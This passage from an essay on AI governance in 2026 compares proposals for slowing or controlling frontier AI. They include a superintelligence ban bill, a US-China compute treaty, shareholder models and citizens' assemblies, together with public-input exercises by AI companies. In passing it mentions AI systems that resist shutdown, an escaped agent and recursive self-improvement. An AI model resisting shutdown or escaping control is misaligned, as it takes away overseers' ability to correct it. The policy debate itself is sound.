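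thezvi doubts that such reports will reveal much when a company would rather they didn't. In thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law while keeping another that it treats as the real one. Still, published plans and incident reports give journalists and voters something to react to. Elected legislatures passed these laws, so the public had some say in them. But neither the European Act nor the laws in California and New York make a developer ask permission before training a more capable system.

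Druzin and colleagues think governments already have a legal duty to do more. They argue that the right to life in international human rights law, combined with the precautionary principle, requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible. If they are right, a government could not defend doing nothing on the grounds that its voters wanted fast progress. That would partly remove decisions about survival from majority control, as constitutions already do with some basic rights. However, lawyers disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, and a duty to regulate AI is much weaker than a duty to ban it.

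### What the midterm elections changed

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). AI was not the main reason. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks it decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but he considers strong legislation on AI much more likely now. Voters elected the people who will write the rules on AI but did not vote directly on those rules. The Cato Institute notes that the measures on data centres were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot.

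The new Democratic majority cannot pass most laws on its own. The morning after the vote, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so a strict law would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

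Hashim nevertheless predicts that a bill regulating the most advanced models will pass in the first months of 2027, and that Trump might even sign it. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) also includes a warning from the journalist Casey Newton, who recalls that Congress argued about social media after the 2016 election but never passed meaningful rules. Judges and juries did most of the regulating instead. Courts can make companies pay for harm they have already caused, but that would not help after an extinction.

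Companies and their owners also spend money to get the legislators they want. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, but that Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Money may matter more in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. Bores, who had campaigned on AI safety, lost a primary after the industry spent heavily against him. There is money on the other side too, from a group with ties to Anthropic that backs candidates who want stricter rules. When a company pays to elect its own regulators, it is harder to claim that they speak for the public, whichever rules the company prefers.

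### What Amodei wants Congress to do

Soon after the election, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI. The speed limits resemble the rule Narayanan has suggested against AI systems improving themselves in a closed loop. Such a rule is a natural place for legislators to begin, since both a sceptic about extinction and the head of a leading developer want one.

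Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This promise has the same weakness as the pauses of 2026, because Anthropic itself would decide whether to stop.

thezvi welcomes much of the outline, including Amodei's wish to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for the harm they do. He finds no explanation of how Amodei would notice that safe development had become impossible. He would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country joined. That question would separate the fear of losing to China, which a treaty might remove, from a belief that AI is worth the risk, which it wouldn't.

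Embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, but thezvi says the companies have not given the evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If access is voluntary, a company can refuse it when there is something to find. A law could fix this by requiring access and punishing refusal.

### What the public has decided so far

Companies have also consulted the public directly. In June 2023 OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an "alignment assembly", in which Americans helped rank the AI risks that worried them most. According to *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023), the results were meant to inform the tests a model must undergo and the criteria for releasing it. Divya Siddarth, one of the project's founders, said experts would have to turn public worries into something measurable, because organisers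 could not simply ask people to design the tests. Andresen thought it neither feasible nor advisable to hold technology back indefinitely because people had not reached a consensus, so the exercise began from the assumption that development would continue.

That year OpenAI also gave ten teams $100,000 each through its "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme. The teams built and tested ways of collecting public views, but OpenAI was not obliged to act on their work. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and changed parts of the document that describes the behaviour it wants.

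Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI had the clearest effect on a model. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles, and about half of these matched ideas in the company's own list. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version and found it about as capable as one trained on the company's, and less biased on a standard test. The company later used one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to train its commercial model Claude 3. This is good evidence that public input can change an AI system's behavior without making it less useful.

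The next table shows how these exercises rate on the Level 0 to Level 5 scale that Ovadya and colleagues devised. They graded Collective Constitutional AI themselves, and the other grades follow their definitions.

| Exercise | What people considered | What changed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment assembly (2023) | Which risks matter most | A list of worries to inform tests | 1 |
| Democratic Inputs grants (2023) | Various questions, to try out methods | New methods, but no company decision | 0 to 1 |
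| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Principles for a chatbot | An experimental model, then one principle in Claude 3 | About 1 |
| OpenAI's survey on model behaviour (2025) | How its models should act | Parts of its written rules | 1 |

None of these exercises let anyone decide whether the company should build its next model. A higher grade would not necessarily change that, because the scale measures how binding a process is, not how important the question is. A company could reach Level 3 by letting citizens make a binding decision about how polite a chatbot should be, while still deciding alone whether to build a superintelligence.

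### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026, would take that decision away from companies. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology, Common Dreams reports. About two-thirds of likely voters supported it in a poll. After the midterms Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pass the ban and the pause, along with a national moratorium on data centres.

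The ban's scope depends heavily on how it defines the banned systems. Common Dreams describes them as capable of surpassing human thinking and of resisting attempts to shut them down. If the final text required both, a developer could argue that the ban didn't cover its system because the system could easily be shut down, and nobody could be sure until they tried. The pause lasts only until an agency writes rules, and a president who wanted to win the AI race could appoint someone to write lenient ones quickly.

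A later Congress could repeal the "permanent" ban. People who put survival first will see this as a flaw, but those who care about consent may welcome it because voters could still change their minds. People in other countries would have no vote on an American law, although a ban would at least spare them a risk from American companies.

The bill would not apply abroad. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants the United States to immediately stop training new frontier models and negotiate a deal with China, so that society can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". Without such a deal, an American halt might not last long enough for much deliberation.

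### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide halt that might last for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.

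Their draft limits the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. Using more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that number. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

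To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect home computers.

The most unusual part is a ban on some research. Each year, better methods have cut the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability to about a third. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and would fit under the limit. Without the ban, governments would have to keep lowering the limit until they were inspecting ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this kind. Inspectors could interview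 them and protect those who report violations.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could admit other powerful states, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. Most of humanity would therefore live under restrictions set by two governments, one of which does not hold free national elections. If a country refused to comply, the council's members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

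Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule. A government could misuse centralised computing, records of who is training what, and lists of researchers to watch. They suggest narrow powers, control shared among several countries, and public visibility into how officials use those powers. But they mainly argue that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control the most powerful technology ever made, with almost no public oversight.

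How convincing this is depends largely on how soon superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Temporary inspections seem a small burden if it is three years away and they would prevent both extinction and an unbeatable ruler. But if it is fifty years away, or if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the technology, people would live under new surveillance for decades to prevent something that was not imminent. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous, so governments should stop early. They also concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and outline smaller steps that could build towards it.

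The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to show what the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice. The statement requires "strong public buy-in" before the ban ends, but Scher and colleagues do not list public approval in their outline of the agreement. They suggest lifting the ban after years of success in making AI systems safe, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring.

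### Shares for everyone

In 2025 Bostrom proposed a very different model, Open Global Investment, in which one or more companies would develop AGI and encourage people all over the world to buy shares in them. The host country's government would regulate the companies, stronger rules would govern how they were run, and legal protections would reassure foreign investors that nobody would seize their property. Other international agreements could be added later. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but thinks it practical if AGI comes soon, because it relies on existing shares and company law rather than a new world organisation.

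The plan might reduce the danger by making rivals less hostile. A Chinese pension fund that owned part of an American developer would have less to fear from the developer's success. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, less hostility leads teams to take fewer risks. But shareholders usually want their company to move quickly, and under the basic plan only the host government's rules could make the company stop.

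The plan mostly shares out the benefits of AI, not the decisions. Shareholders' votes are normally proportional to the shares they own, so someone with $100 of shares in a $1 trillion company would have one ten-billionth of the vote. Hundreds of millions of people couldn't afford even that. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, which would spread the profits more fairly, but officials would then vote instead of the citizens.

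### A citizens' assembly that could say no

At Level 4 of the scale that Ovadya and colleagues describe, a law could require a binding assembly whenever a developer planned to train a system above a certain size. Members chosen by lot would hear from the developer, its critics and independent inspectors, and the project could not begin without the members' approval. The law would also need a procedure for setting aside a decision that nobody could carry out, and penalties large enough to deter a rich company from going ahead without approval.

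Ireland has combined such a body with a wider vote. Its Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members of the public, began to consider the country's strict abortion law in late 2016 and recommended changing it the following spring. Parliament then called a referendum, and in May 2018 about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly's members had time to study the question but could only make recommendations, and the whole electorate made the decision. The process took about a year and a half, which would be reasonable for deciding whether to build a superintelligence at all but far too slow for responding to an escaped agent.

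An assembly would probably lower the risk of extinction if its members were as cautious as the public in current Western polls. If they were eager for cures, they might approve a project that the inspectors considered unsafe. A government could guard against this by requiring two approvals, one from the inspectors on safety and one from the assembly on whether the project is worth having. A dangerous project would then go ahead only if both made a mistake.

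### Comparing the proposals

The accord is in the table for comparison because it roughly describes the situation at the end of 2026. The effects on extinction risk are judgments that assume the danger is serious.

| Proposal | Who decides | Can it stop a project? | Likely effect on extinction risk | The public's share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company, with an auditor | Only if the company agrees | Small reduction | Almost none | Nobody can enforce it |
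| Amodei's outline | Companies, under rules set by Congress | It could slow one or block full self-improvement | Moderate reduction if the limits are strict | Through elections | Development continues |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Congress and a new agency | Yes, in the United States | Large reduction at home, less if others continue | Through elections | It does not bind other countries |
| Draft agreement | The United States and China | Yes, almost anywhere | Largest reduction, if it holds | Very little | Two governments hold great power |
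| Open Global Investment | Companies, shareholders and a host government | Only the government can | Unclear | In proportion to wealth | Investors may prefer speed |
| Binding citizens' assembly | Citizens chosen by lot | Yes, where the law applies | Depends on what members want | Large, through a small sample | Too slow for emergencies |

The proposals that could do most to prevent extinction differ from those that would give the public most power, but some of them could be combined. Governments could adopt the limits in the draft agreement and add a rule that nobody may raise them without public approval, through a referendum or a citizens' assembly in each country willing to hold one. This extra condition could lengthen the halt but not shorten it, and a longer halt would delay possible cures and give a secret project more time to succeed. China's government would probably not let its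 citizens vote, so the veto would belong mainly to people in democracies, who still far outnumber the few executives and officials who hold it now.
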